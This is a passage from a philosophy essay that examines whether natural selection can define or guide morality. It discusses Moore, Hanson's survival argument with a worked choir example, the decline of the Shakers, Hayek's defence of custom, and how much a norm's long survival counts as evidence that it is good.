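A more serious reply is that "good" and "favoured by selection" might express different ideas of the same property, even though they are not synonyms. People knew what "water" meant long before chemists discovered by experiment that water is H2O. Moore did not clearly separate ideas from properties, so his argument, as he stated it, does not rule out this possibility for "good".

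Philosophers who side with Moore reply that goodness isn't like water. Derek Parfit argued that the idea of water has a gap in it, because it is the idea of whatever stuff explains the behaviour of what fills lakes and rivers. H2O turned out to fill that gap. He thought the idea of goodness has no such gap, because to be good is just to be good, not to be whatever plays some explanatory role.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar point with an imaginary second earth, and their example can be adapted to fitness. Suppose that fitness guides how people use "good" on one planet, and happiness guides it on another. A visitor from the first planet calls a miserable but fast-growing society good, and her host on the second calls it bad. If "good" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things, like two people who use "bank", one for a riverside and the other for a lender.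 But they seem to disagree, which suggests that they are talking about the same thing and that neither planet's usage settles what it is. Philosophers haven't reached a consensus on these questions.

So the property version of the constitutive claim survives Moore's objection, though with difficulty. It still needs evidence. Chemists had reason to identify water with H2O because they could split water into hydrogen and oxygen, recombine them, and explain water's behaviour. Someone who identifies goodness with fitness needs comparable evidence, and might offer two kinds.

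Even if evolution explains why people make moral judgements, that does not show that "good" means "favoured by selection". The chemistry of H2O explains what water does, whereas evolution explains, at most, what people believe about goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates an empirical sense of "morality", meaning the judgements and feelings people actually have, from a normative sense, meaning how people ought to live. Explaining morality in the first sense does not by itself reveal what it requires in the second. Similarly, a historian can explain why Babylonian priests began studying the planets without learning where Jupiter will be next year.

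The other kind of evidence would be a good match with clear cases. If goodness consists in fitness, we should find that selection favours the norms people are most sure are good. Where it doesn't, we should find some sign that people were mistaken.

### What Richards and Curry defend

Two well-known defences of evolutionary ethics could be mistaken for defences of the constitutive claim. In *A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, argued that evolution has built human beings to act for the good of their community, that acting this way is what people mean by being moral, and that each person therefore ought to do so. In reply to Hume's objection that an "ought" cannot be derived from facts alone, he pointed out that people do sometimes draw one from facts, given a suitable background of causes. For example,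 they conclude from a lightning strike that thunder ought to follow.

This "ought" only expresses an expectation. If no thunder comes, the listener was wrong about the weather, but nothing blameworthy has happened. Evolution may also have made people aggressive towards strangers, and if so, they "ought" to be aggressive in the same sense. Richards can exclude that conclusion because he has already tied morality to the good of the community. But then the community's good determines which dispositions are moral, while evolution explains why people have them. A disposition to help one's neighbours would meet his standard even where it no longer gave an adaptive advantage.

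Curry follows Hume in holding that values come from human passions, and adds that evolution explains the passions. On his view, moral values are the immediate aims of the motives that evolved to make people cooperate. A parent's immediate aim is to keep the child warm and fed, although the motive evolved because parents who had it left more descendants. Curry compares goodness to sweetness. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and once we understand that, it makes no sense to ask whether sugar is really sweet.

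This comparison counts against the constitutive claim. Saccharin is sweet although it supplies no energy, because sweetness depends on our sense of taste, not on the advantage that produced that sense. If goodness works the same way, a norm that fits people's cooperative feelings is good whether or not it still raises anyone's fitness. Curry accepts, without further argument, that it is a mistake to infer goodness from the direction of evolution, what is natural or what already exists. He judges whether a passion is moral by whether it promotes the common good.

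Curry's wider claim that none of the eight supposed fallacies applies to his own theory is mostly convincing, although he supports it partly by reading Moore as placing goodness in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Moore more plausibly presents him as holding that moral judgements are true or false whatever anyone feels. The comparison with sweetness is also limited, because people argue about whether to act on a moral feeling, or even whether to try to lose it, while nobody campaigns to stop people from finding sugar sweet. Revenge, for example, is on Curry's list of evolved social behaviours, but many people who feel a desire for it think they would be better without that desire.

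### Hanson and his readers

In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson lists the charge of naturalistic fallacy among the ways intellectuals resisted applying Darwin to policy. He answers in one sentence that the fallacy is no more a criticism of this approach than of any other concrete claim about where moral value lies.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, several readers found this baffling. One wrote that anyone who recommends social Darwinism has to show that the policies it suggests are desirable, and that predicting what will win in the long run doesn't show this. He gave the example of someone who proposes raising interest rates to reduce inflation, and a critic who says that lower inflation would do harm. It would be very odd, he wrote, to reply that one could make the same complaint about any proposal with undesirable effects. Another reader thought the whole essay should have been about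 the charge.

Someone, apparently Hanson, replies in the thread that he had Moore in mind. He adds that Moore's argument works equally against any specific account of goodness, and that few people who want to use "the greatest good for the greatest number" feel any need to prove that this is what "good" means.

This is right as an answer to Moore. The open-question argument applies equally to fitness and pleasure, and a critic who uses it against Hanson while calling pleasure good by definition is inconsistent. But the argument does not affect whatever other support each theory has, and the theories differ a good deal in that support. A hedonist who gives up the definition can still point out that almost everyone who has had a toothache agrees the pain was bad, apart from anything it led to. It is hard to find a similar case where people agree that a rise in expected descendants was good,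 apart from anything it did for anybody. So the readers are right that pointing to other theories' difficulties is not an argument for one's own.

Their demand has less force against what Hanson actually recommends. According to another reply in the thread, the normative argument lies in the essay's phrase about most things that people want to promote. This is the survival argument, which starts from whatever ends people have. It satisfies Hume in the same way as advice to a commuter who already wants to get to Grand Central. The argument may or may not work, but it doesn't require goodness to consist in fitness.

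Hanson comes closer to the constitutive claim when he writes that the independence of morals from evolution makes much less sense now that we see each culture's morals as a product of its cultural evolution. One reader answered that this confuses a theory with the process by which people arrive at it. Physics also has a cultural history. Astronomers learned from their teachers, copied prestigious people and dropped unpopular ideas, but none of this affected the orbit of Mars. Hanson need not grant the reader's assumption that there are moral truths to discover, but if there are none, it doesn't follow that fitness takes their place.

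### Testing the claim on cases

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has imagined an offer to kill you now and use your atoms to make whatever would most effectively spread copies of your genes. This is about the best offer anyone could make for your genetic fitness, but most people would find it abhorrent.

In a milder version, nobody dies. The surgeon replaces your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that steers you towards safe places with plenty of food at least as well as the enjoyment did. If the loss would make you less attractive to a partner, the surgeon makes up for that too. Your fitness rises slightly, and you lose only the pleasure of looking at scenery. If goodness consisted in genetic fitness, the operation would be a small improvement.

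Soares was making a psychological point, that people do not aim to spread their genes. That doesn't by itself refute the constitutive claim, because people can fail to want what is good. But a defender who gives this reply has to say that nearly everyone makes a grave moral error by refusing the offer, and has to support that with something other than the claim in dispute.

A defender might instead appeal to the fitness of a culture. This avoids Soares's cases but is open to others. Selection would still favour Culture A, which outgrew its happier neighbour in the earlier example, even if life there were so wretched that its members wished they had never been born. Spencer would have condemned its norms, because he required that life be worth living. The constitutive claim has no such condition, so it implies that Culture A's norms are better than its neighbour's. The psychologist Raymond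 Cattell built an ethics on the survival of groups, but most people who care about their culture want more for it than a large population.

In other cases, people treat one another the same way and only their surroundings change. A group of planters, for example, keeps slaves, which helps the group grow. Then somebody invents a harvesting machine, slaves cost more to feed than their work brings in, and groups that hire a few mechanics begin to do better. The constitutive claim implies that slavery there was good until the machine arrived and then became bad, although the owners treated the slaves no differently. The claim ends up correctly classing slavery as bad, but for a reason that has nothing to do with what is wrong with it.

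In some cases, norms could not differ in fitness at all. One example is a remote island where everyone knows that a volcano will kill them all within the year. Nobody can leave, and no word of how they lived will reach anyone else. Whatever norms they follow, they will leave no descendants and no imitators, so no norm is fitter than any other. The constitutive claim then implies that a norm of looking after the sick would be no better than a norm of tormenting them.

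A defender of the constitutive claim can accept all these results and reply that selection shaped our reactions to such cases, so those reactions are poor evidence of what is good. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and it threatens other moral standards as well as fitness. It doesn't help the constitutive claim much, though, because distrusting these reactions removes the evidence against identifying goodness with fitness without providing any evidence for it.

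## The argument that every value needs survivors

Hanson relies on the survival argument instead of the constitutive claim. In *Our Big Oops*, he imagines a reader who doesn't mind being maladaptive as long as she achieves her other goals. He answers that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who hopes to achieve something through a long line of descendants needs that line to last. The full argument extends this reasoning from families to anything that could carry a value into the future.

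### From goals to carriers

Hanson gives the fullest version in *Neo Social Darwinism*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person wants some end, X, to prosper long after her death.
2. For most such ends, she can help only by promoting carriers now. These are things that will last and tend to promote X, or things that will lead to others that do.
3. Natural selection, including selection among cultures, is our main account of which things last and what they tend to promote.
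4. So natural selection can advise her on how to promote X, whatever X is.

Suppose a woman founds a choir because she wants people to go on singing Renaissance church music after she is dead. That will take singers, teachers, donors and listeners. If she finds that most of the choirs that lasted for centuries ran their own schools, she has a good reason to start one. She can act on this finding without valuing survival for its own sake.

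Hanson considers some ways around the second step. A person could try to live a very long time, make very durable objects or arrange long-term contracts, but he thinks these currently have relatively little long-term influence. Founding a religion or a movement might do more, but he counts that as an ordinary move within cultural evolution.

In *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive*, another post on his blog, he argues for a stronger version of the premise, that no goal gets very far into the future unless creatures living then hold it and are adaptive enough to withstand the competition. This goes too far. Virgil's poems needed people to preserve them, but those people didn't have to share his religion. Christian monks copied the poems for centuries, so much of what Virgil's Roman admirers loved outlived nearly everyone who shared their outlook.

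Being "adaptive enough" is also only a minimum. Hanson goes further in the same post, advising people to prefer innovations that serve many goals, because an innovation tied to one goal loses its value when that goal disappears. By this reasoning, the founder would do better to invent a new way of raising money than a new way of teaching five-part harmony, since far more organisations could use it. But her goal was the harmony, so the fundraising method's wider usefulness matters to her only if it leads to more singing or if she also cares about those other organisations.

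One reader objected that something useful for only fifty years could do more good over five hundred years than something slightly useful forever, if it made society much richer in the meantime. Hanson's second step allows for this, because a short-lived thing can promote a lasting one. The argument requires only that the chain of causes leading to X doesn't break, so not everything a person supports has to be adaptive.

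### The price of lasting

So far the argument gives the founder a reason to care about survival, but not how much of the music she should give up for it. A simple invented model helps here. Suppose a value yields an amount $v$ in each period, and at the end of each period it survives into the next with probability $s$. Once it dies out, it never returns. Its expected total is

$$v + vs + vs^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{1-s}$$

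The founder can run her choir in two ways. A pure choir sings only Renaissance music and gives ten concerts a season, but it struggles for money and has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the next season. A compromised choir gives four Renaissance concerts and six of film music. It sells more tickets and has a 97 per cent chance of reaching the next season.

The pure choir lasts ten seasons on average, so its expected total is 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100 Renaissance concerts. The compromised choir lasts about 33 seasons on average, so its expected total is 4/(1 − 0.97), or about 133. If the founder wants as much of this music as possible and doesn't care when the concerts take place, she should choose the compromise. The survival argument is at its most persuasive here, because she gets more of what she values in total by accepting less of it each year.

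However, the compromised choir's total expected concerts don't exceed the pure choir's until the forty-fifth season. If the founder gives less weight to later concerts, the compromised choir may never come out ahead.

Suppose that each season counts for only nine-tenths as much to her as the one before. With a discount factor $d$, the total becomes $v/(1-ds)$:

| | Renaissance concerts per season | Chance of surviving each season | Expected total, no discount | Expected total, discount factor 0.9 |
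|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure choir | 10 | 0.90 | 100 | 52.6 |
| Compromised choir | 4 | 0.97 | 133.3 | 31.5 |

The ranking reverses, although neither choir has changed. The two totals are equal at a discount factor of about 0.984, so the compromise is better only if she discounts each season by less than about 1.6 per cent. The discount represents only how much less she cares about later seasons, because $s$ already includes the chance that the choir will close.

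The model leaves out a lot, including how real choirs split, merge and inspire imitators. A successful choir might found a dozen others, which would strengthen the case for survival. But the argument would still depend on how much a person cares about the distant future, and selection can't determine how much she should care.

### How much people care about the future

Hanson doubts that most people care very much about what happens after they die. In *Who Cares About The Future?*, he concludes from polls that people care a fair bit about what then happens to their children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews. He estimates that they give anything else after their deaths less than about 1 per cent weight.

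Law and Syropoulos (2026) seem to find the opposite, reporting that most Americans, whatever their politics, say they care about people who will live centuries from now. Good Good Good's *New study* describes what appears to be the same research, based on two online surveys of 1,000 American adults in total. The respondents also underestimated how much other Americans cared.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Someone can sincerely say that she cares about people in the year 2400 and still spend almost nothing on them, because saying so requires no sacrifice, and Hanson was asking about priorities. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) also note that earlier research consistently found that people feel less concern and responsibility for others the further in the future those others live. Similarly, one of Hanson's readers said that he cared a great deal about the far future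 in principle, but that in practice he was almost entirely concerned with his own affairs in the near future, which he understood and could influence.

Low concern of this kind makes a large difference in the choir example. If the founder expects to live for ten more seasons and gives any concert after her death 1 per cent of the weight of one in her lifetime, the pure choir is worth about 65 to her and the compromised one about 36. She would have to give concerts after her death nearly half the weight of those in her lifetime before the compromise became better.

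Hanson expects some people to say they care only about the present. He asks them what they would tell a drug addict who sought pleasure now "at the cost of plausibly dying in a few months". Most people would urge the addict to stop, even if he said he didn't care about next year. So not caring about the future doesn't always settle what a person should do.

But an addict who dies loses years of his own life that we can expect he would be glad of if he recovered, while the founder loses none of hers if the choir closes two centuries after her death. A person who neglects distant generations may be selfish, but she isn't harming herself as the addict is. Hanson could reply that the addict ought to consider his later self, who doesn't exist yet either, and that future people deserve the same consideration. That may be right, but it is a moral argument about what we owe to future people, and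 it doesn't follow from the survival argument's claims about selection.

Hanson also admits that appeals to the distant future look suspicious when hardly anyone cares about it. People who justify present policies by their long-run evolutionary effects may want those policies for other reasons. He replies that the same suspicion applies to every framework that justifies present acts by distant results. That is true, but the suspicion is stronger for a framework that lets the user choose whose fitness counts and over how long, because almost any policy raises the fitness of something over some period.

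### When the means becomes the end

Hanson concedes that selection is only a means in this argument, but he predicts that people's freedom to choose their own ends won't feel very significant. He thinks evolutionary considerations will affect people's plans for most ends so thoroughly that they will seem nearly as important as the ends themselves. People are also bad at telling very useful means from ultimate ends, so evolving well "will seem a lot like an ultimate end" to those who follow his advice.

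This is psychologically plausible. People who start saving money for a purpose sometimes come to enjoy having it more than they would spending it. A reader objected that people can make the distinction well enough but sensibly ignore it because it seldom affects a decision. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that if people seldom need the distinction, they have probably had little reason to get good at it.

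The distinction matters whenever the means and the end conflict. Suppose the founder's successors discover that the choir would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each season if it dropped Renaissance music entirely. It would then last a thousand seasons on average but give no Renaissance concerts. Anyone who remembered that the choir was founded to perform Renaissance music would reject the plan, but trustees who had come to value survival for itself would accept it.

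This confusion, which Hanson predicts, may also spread through selection. An organisation whose leaders value growth for its own sake will probably grow faster, other things equal, than one whose leaders keep asking whether growth still serves its purpose. Over time, more organisations would then have leaders of the first kind. Anyone who uses selection as a guide therefore has to guard against this mistake.

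Hanson's prediction is a reason for caution about treating fitness as a standard, though it doesn't weaken the survival argument, since people can misuse good advice. If evolving well merely feels like an ultimate end, that feeling is no evidence that it is one, and verdicts based on it have no more authority than the founder's love of the music gave them.

### Who loses if the Amish win?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. In his talk, Hanson urged the audience to look at culture from the outside and warned that humanity's main engine was in danger. But from the outside, the paper argues, nothing seems to have gone wrong if the Amish replace liberal Western culture, because selection is working as it should when a more adaptive culture replaces a less adaptive one.

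The reader agreed that it would be bad to lose what Hanson fears losing, such as liberal values and innovation, but noted that the people who judge this bad belong to a culture that values those things. If that is the whole worry, it would be simpler to say that our fertility is falling, illiberal groups are growing, and we don't want them to replace us.

Hanson confirmed in the comments that this is the idea. People value things about their culture that will disappear if very different cultures replace it. He added that people in the Roman Empire who liked its culture should have wanted to prevent its fall and replacement by Christian culture. He said the outside view was meant to show people that the threat to their culture comes from outside. The reply was that this still isn't an outside view, because the loss is bad only to people who value what the culture preserves.

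A doctor's scan can reveal a tumour that the patient can't feel, which is useful because the patient wants to live. Similarly, studying selection from outside might reveal a danger that liberals would otherwise miss, though it is a danger only by their own values. The evolutionary framework is therefore useful, but by answering this way Hanson gives up any suggestion that it provides a neutral judgement between cultures.

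An Amish father who wants his great-grandchildren to farm and pray as he does could use the same argument to justify having a large family and keeping his children away from the city. The argument thus supports opposite goals for him and his liberal neighbour, and it gives no reason why one of them rather than the other ought to succeed. At most, it shows that the liberal has a problem the Amish father doesn't have, because fewer children will inherit the liberal's values. It can't show that this makes those values worse than the Amish father's.

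Commenters suggested two ways to make the worry less partisan. One is that modern culture is now so global that its fall would probably do widespread damage. An Amish farmer also has reason to fear a collapse that brings violence or the end of modern medicine. But the collapse causes that harm, and a slow, peaceful replacement over three centuries might avoid most of it. The other compares drift to the build-up of harmful mutations, so that a culture gets worse at achieving whatever it values. That would give people of every outlook a reason to worry, but it is a different claim, because the members of a culture can be very good at getting what they want and still have few children.

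### Goods that are complete when people live them

The Shakers, a celibate sect that ran short of recruits, are a difficult case for the view that every value needs survivors. Their founder, Ann Lee, came to New York from England in 1774 with eight followers. According to *Communistic Societies*, a chapter of the federal *Census of Religious Bodies* for 1926, missionary work had raised their membership to 5,000 by 1835. The census counted 1,728 Shakers in 1890, 516 in 1906, 367 in 1916 and 192 in 1926.

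Kate Lucky reported in Commonweal in 2019 that 92 Shakers remained in 1936 and eight in 1986. In 2017 she met the two remaining members, Brother Arnold Hadd and Sister June Carpenter, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine. The Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026) reports that Carpenter died in November 2026. That left Hadd, Sister April Baxter, who had joined the year before, and a novice. WAMC's *Hancock Shaker Village CEO on departure, legacy* (2026) gives the membership as two.

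Few of the orphans the Shakers raised stayed as adults. Converts became rarer, the Shakers were reluctant to seek them out, and stricter state laws eventually took away their right to adopt. Shaker norms have done very badly by any measure of fitness that counts members.

It is much less clear that the Shakers failed by their own standards. "We're not prefiguring heaven—we're living it," Hadd told Lucky, and said the community's future was a matter of faith, not numbers. If a life of shared work and worship is good in itself, a Shaker who lived that way in 1840 fully achieved that good. The closing of her village sixty years later didn't diminish it, just as a friend's death doesn't make the friendship worthless.

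The choir model allows for this in a limited way. The pure choir will almost certainly close, but its expected total is still 100 concerts, and no later event removes them. The model can't represent someone who isn't trying to maximise a total. A man who keeps a promise to his dying brother usually wants to keep that promise, not to increase the number of kept promises in the world over the next thousand years.

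Hanson can fairly reply that his argument covers only ends people want to promote after they die, and that he says "most" ends, not all. But this limits the argument a good deal. Many of the things people care about most, such as being a good friend or living honestly, are at least partly of the Shaker kind. People can learn little about these ends from selection beyond what they need in order to live that way now.

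The Shakers aren't a perfect counterexample either, because they do care about the future. The statement in *Communistic Societies*, which a Shaker trustee revised and approved, describes believers as certain that true Shaker living would revive, but not greatly concerned whether this would happen in the existing communities or in new forms. Hadd said it would be "great and glorious" if people came. In 2007, the community also sold the right to develop its land, which a conservation easement now reserves for farming and forestry. The easement is one of the long-term contracts Hanson mentions, though it will protect the fields much better than it protects the faith.

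A shared life also needs enough people to share it. Hadd told Lucky that he was cook, farmer, business manager and host, and could hardly keep up. He called his life both a wonderful privilege and a dreary, horrible existence. Part of the trouble was that only two people were left to carry on a way of life designed for a village. So declining numbers can damage a good that people fully achieve just by living it, even if nobody is thinking about the next century.

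### Surviving as something else

An adviser concerned with adaptive fitness might have told the Shakers in 1840 to allow marriage. They might then have thousands of descendants today, still running large farms and making plain chairs. But Ann Lee, their early leader, believed that the uncontrolled use of sex was the root of evil. If the movement had survived by giving up celibacy, it would have abandoned one of the main things it existed to promote.

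This objection applies well beyond celibacy. Hanson reasons that someone who wants to promote X has reason to help people like her multiply, since they are the most likely to promote it later. But people like her may be the ones dying out. If she makes her successors more adaptive, they may be less like her and may eventually stop caring about X.

The earlier calculation assumed that the compromised choir would always give four Renaissance concerts a season. Suppose instead that its audience keeps asking for more film music, and the number of Renaissance concerts falls by 5 per cent each season. The expected total is then 4/(1 − 0.97 × 0.95), or about 51, roughly half the pure choir's. A decline of slightly more than 1 per cent a season would be enough to remove the compromise's whole advantage. Anyone who makes concessions so that a value will last therefore has to consider how faithfully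 the survivors will keep it.

A defender of Hanson can point out that not every change destroys a value. The Shakers once danced and shouted for hours in worship, and by 2017 they sat quietly on benches and used computers and mobile phones. Hadd still regarded them as Shakers. People can lose little by adapting if they give up only what they don't much care about. Hanson also notes, while discussing war, that staying loyal to one's principles when betrayal would be advantageous can be a sound cultural strategy. But a person can't distinguish a harmless concession from one that destroys X unless she knows which parts of X matter, and she can't learn that from a record of what has survived.

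The last two Shaker communities disagreed on this point. In 1965, the community at Canterbury, New Hampshire, decided that neither village would accept new members and said that the sect would live on as history and principles. Sabbathday Lake refused to stop taking converts. Their bitter argument over who counted as a real Shaker ended when Canterbury's last member died.

Plenty of Shaker culture has survived in other forms. The Metropolitan Museum in New York displays Shaker work, and many people who have never met a Shaker know the tune "Simple Gifts". But Hadd told The Christian Century that it annoyed him when visitors to Sabbathday Lake took the Shakers for a guild of furniture makers, which he said was about as far from the truth as it could be. The furniture has lasted partly because anyone can own a Shaker chair without becoming celibate or giving up their property. Someone who loves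 good design would call this a success, but for Hadd it preserves almost nothing of what he values.

### Guessing what will last

The survival argument also works only if people can predict, at least roughly, what will last. Several of Hanson's readers doubted that they can. One argued that so many decisions by independent people lie between us and the far future that it would be irrational to care about more than the next generation or two. Another rejected the comparison with the addict, arguing that people ignore the distant future because they correctly see that they can't predict it.

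Hanson added a note to the essay in reply. He agreed that people should concentrate on near-term results if nobody can usefully predict the future, but he has spent his career arguing that they can. He offered as evidence *The Age of Em*, his book about a future society of human minds copied into computers. In the comments, someone who appears to be Hanson complained that his critics kept asserting, without proof, that prediction was impossible. They hadn't proved it, but the book doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody can yet check whether its detailed forecast is right.

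The Shakers' history gives some support to both sides. They grew from nine people in 1774 to about 5,000 in 1835. An observer who extended that rate would have predicted nearly three million Shakers by 1896. A more careful observer would have noticed that a celibate sect can grow only by recruiting, and that it would shrink quickly if recruitment slowed. She couldn't have predicted when the decline would come, but she would have known to watch recruitment. Hanson thinks evolutionary analysis can provide roughly this kind of help, which has some value.

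Choosing between the two choirs requires more precision than that. If the compromised choir's chance of surviving each season is 96 per cent instead of 97, its expected total falls from 133 to 100, the same as the pure choir's. At 95 per cent, it falls to 80. Nobody can estimate a choir's yearly chance of survival to within a percentage point over several centuries, let alone a moral norm's.

Uncertainty can also favour planning for the long term. Suppose the founder thinks the compromised choir's chance of survival is equally likely to be 96 or 98 per cent. The totals are 100 and 200, so the average is 150, compared with 133 for a certain 97 per cent. The pure choir gains much less from the same doubt. If its chance is equally likely to be 89 or 91 per cent, its average total is about 101. Small improvements in survival matter more when survival is already likely, so a founder who doesn't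 discount the future may do better to choose the more durable choir even when she is unsure of the odds. But much of the benefit comes from the possibility that she has been too pessimistic, which is an uncomfortable reason to give up six concerts a season now.

A reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* suggested diversity as the answer to threats that nobody can foresee. This seems sensible, and it fits the survival argument well. The founder could support both a small pure choir and a larger one that mixes its programmes, and give copies of the music to libraries in several countries. If all the choirs close, someone may still find the scores and start again, as singers have done with other forgotten music.

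Without a good theory of what makes choirs last, she could also copy those that have lasted for centuries, assuming that whatever kept them going still works. How well this serves her depends on whether conditions have changed, and on whether those choirs survived because of their music or in spite of it.

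## Whether long survival is evidence that a norm is worth keeping

According to the evidential claim, a norm's age counts in its favour even if nobody can explain what the norm does. The founder of a choir reasons the same way when copying choirs that have lasted for centuries.

### Hayek on custom

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known modern version of the claim that long survival is evidence a norm is worth keeping in his last books. Perote-Peña (2025) explains in *F. A. Hayek’s Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* that Hayek traced rules of conduct to three sources. Instinct supplies rules suited to small bands of hunter-gatherers, and reasoning supplies a few more. The rest, including the rules of property and trade, spread because the groups that followed them prospered and grew. A merchant can repay a stranger he will never meet again without knowing that honest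 towns attract more trade. Hayek concluded that people are often "served better by custom than by understanding".

If he was right, a reformer who sees no purpose in a custom and abolishes it may be throwing away something useful. Hayek didn't think this ruled out reform. Hanson, in *More Fatal Conceits*, quotes passages from Hayek's *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that allow people to criticise and reject inherited morals, cautiously and one piece at a time. One of them suggests that new factual knowledge has already weakened the case for traditional sexual morality. (Scholars disagree about how much of the book Hayek's editor wrote.)

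Hanson also sees a difficulty in Hayek's use of the theory to defend markets. Cultural evolution has often led simple societies to prevent capitalism, and it has led governments late in a civilisation's life to restrict it. It also produced the modern interest in socialism, so Hanson asks why Hayek should call that interest a mistake. He answers that Hayek really relied on economic theory, and on the unusual wealth and growth of capitalist places and periods. That is evidence about what markets do, and it would be just as good if markets were new.

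### The manioc case

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich supplies the most persuasive example of knowledge that nobody can state. Bitter manioc is a root crop that contains compounds which release cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make it safe by a process that takes several days:

1. They scrape the roots, which removes the outer layers, where much of the poison is.
2. They grate what is left. This breaks open the cells, and an enzyme in the root starts to release the cyanide.
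3. They wash the pulp, which carries away more of the poison and separates the starch and fibre from the liquid.
4. They boil the liquid, which drives off the cyanide and leaves a drink.
5. They let the starch and fibre stand for two more days, so that more cyanide can escape, and then bake them.

Henrich imagines a mother who reasonably wonders whether all this work is necessary. She experiments and finds that boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea, so she drops the other steps and saves hours a day. Her family seems fine, but enough cyanide remains to poison them slowly. Goitre or nerve damage may appear only years later, when nobody would think to blame the cooking. She would have done better to follow the custom, even without understanding it.

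Portuguese traders brought manioc from South America to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and centuries later chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some regions. Africans developed other methods, such as long soaking, but these are also tempting to shorten. In part of what was then Zaire, researchers including the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling linked konzo, a disease that permanently cripples the legs, to soaking the roots too briefly, which families did to sell them sooner.

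Custom has sometimes been right when scientists were wrong. According to *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020), there was a near-consensus among Western scientists until the 1960s that inbreeding was harmless. A reformer who consulted the best available biology in 1950 could have concluded that the taboo on marriage between brothers and sisters had no medical basis, but advances in genetics later showed that it did.

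The people who made this taboo may have known the reason for it, though. Cofnas reports a survey of sixty societies by the anthropologist William Durham, who found that people in twenty of them said incest produces unhealthy children. Pope Gregory I gave a similar reason for forbidding marriage between cousins in the late sixth century. Later generations kept the rule and forgot the reason, which could still be a good one. But the ban on cousin marriage has another possible explanation. The Church inherited the property of people who died without heirs, and its rules against adoption, polygyny and cousin marriage made such deaths more likely. We can't tell from the age of the ban which explanation is right.

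Manioc is also a favourable case because a household can prepare its own food differently from its neighbours, and neighbours can copy the households whose children grow up healthy. Many small trials could plausibly build up a complicated recipe without any whole society dying out. This matters for Hanson's argument because norms that a whole society has to share, such as marriage rules, get far fewer trials. Even many trials don't always suffice. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, partly because most patients recovered anyway. When feedback is slow or confusing, inherited knowledge is more valuable, but its mistakes are also harder to detect.

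### Useful beliefs and true ones

In *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality*, an October 2026 post, Hanson argues that policy experts should set aside ordinary moral beliefs, however well those beliefs have survived. He compares them to astrology, which an individual may have good reasons to indulge in but which is no basis for policy.

He uses "folk morality" to mean the belief that stable moral rules apply to everyone everywhere, and that people should try hard to obey them whether or not their society rewards it. People who hold this belief also think that humanity is gradually discovering the rules, and that our ancestors and other cultures today are therefore more mistaken than we are.

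Hanson thinks moral rules keep varying instead of converging on the truth, for three reasons. Cultures need different and changing rules, or selection has nothing to act on. Selection works against people who obey rules more strictly than their society rewards. People also accept the morals that others teach them and can't offer evidence that would convince an outsider.

He adds that cultural evolution favoured folk morality, just as it favoured superstition and religion. On this view, long survival is much better evidence that a belief was useful than that it was true. Astrology may have stayed popular for two thousand years because people found it comforting or because it helped them stop dithering, and its popularity doesn't show that planets influence marriages.

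This creates a problem for Hanson's advice, because if long survival is a reason to keep a norm, it is also a reason to keep folk morality, which on his account came from the same process as everything else he wants to protect. Societies advised by people who regard all morals as adaptations have hardly any track record. He could reply that only the experts need the new theory and everyone else can go on as before, but people copy the prestigious, so the experts' view may spread. A reader also objected that it matters whether there are any moral truths. If there are, an expert who thinks only about adaptation could be leaving out the most important part of the subject.

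### How much survival proves

We can measure the strength of the evidence by a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{bad})}$$

Updating on a norm's survival means multiplying the prior odds that the norm is good by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier it is to survive if it is good than if it is bad. "Good" must mean something other than "favoured by selection" here, or the evidence is worthless. It could mean, for example, that people live better with the norm than without it.

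Take a hundred invented norms, half of them good and half bad. If 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones last five hundred years, the ratio is 3. Thirty good norms and ten bad ones survive, so a surviving norm has a 75 per cent chance of being good. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What selection is like | Good norms that survive | Bad norms that survive | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a survivor is good |
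|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, and favours good norms | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Strong, and favours bad norms | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 25% |

In the last row, a norm's survival is evidence against it. A high ratio, and a conclusion that still applies today, require five conditions:

- **Variation.** People must have tried alternatives. A norm that never had a rival hasn't beaten anything. Independent trials also add up, so if five unconnected societies keep the same rule and each case has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 7.6. If four of them copied it from the fifth, it may be little more than 1.5.
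- **Faithful copying.** The norm people follow now must be the one that survived. In *Overly Smooth Drained Strict Costly Norms*, Hanson argues that people once learned norms by watching those around them, but now increasingly put them into words that strangers can apply. This probably loses local detail that made the norms work, although he allows that averaging many local versions may sometimes keep what was best in them.
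- **Strong selection.** Bad norms must disappear fairly often.
- **A similar environment.** Whatever made the norm useful must still be present.
- **Selection for something we value.** The norms that win must tend to be the ones that make life better.

A change of environment can cancel much of the benefit of the other conditions. Suppose a norm that was good in the past has a 60 per cent chance of being good now, and one that was bad has a 10 per cent chance. If a norm was equally likely to have been good or bad in the past, it has a 35 per cent chance of being good today before we take its survival into account. If good norms are three times as likely to survive as bad ones, survival raises this to 47.5 per cent, but the norm is still slightly more likely to be bad than good.

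Hanson himself gives reasons to doubt the last condition. In *The Past And Future Of Good And Evil*, he argues that the strongest selection has generally come from parts of life that people consider close to evil. Foragers became cleverer mostly by conspiring against each other while pretending to serve the group. In the farming era, war drove cultural evolution most, and religions and norms changed to support it. If so, an old norm of obeying commanders or despising foreigners may have lasted because it helped armies win, and its age is little evidence that anyone should want it.

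### Footbinding

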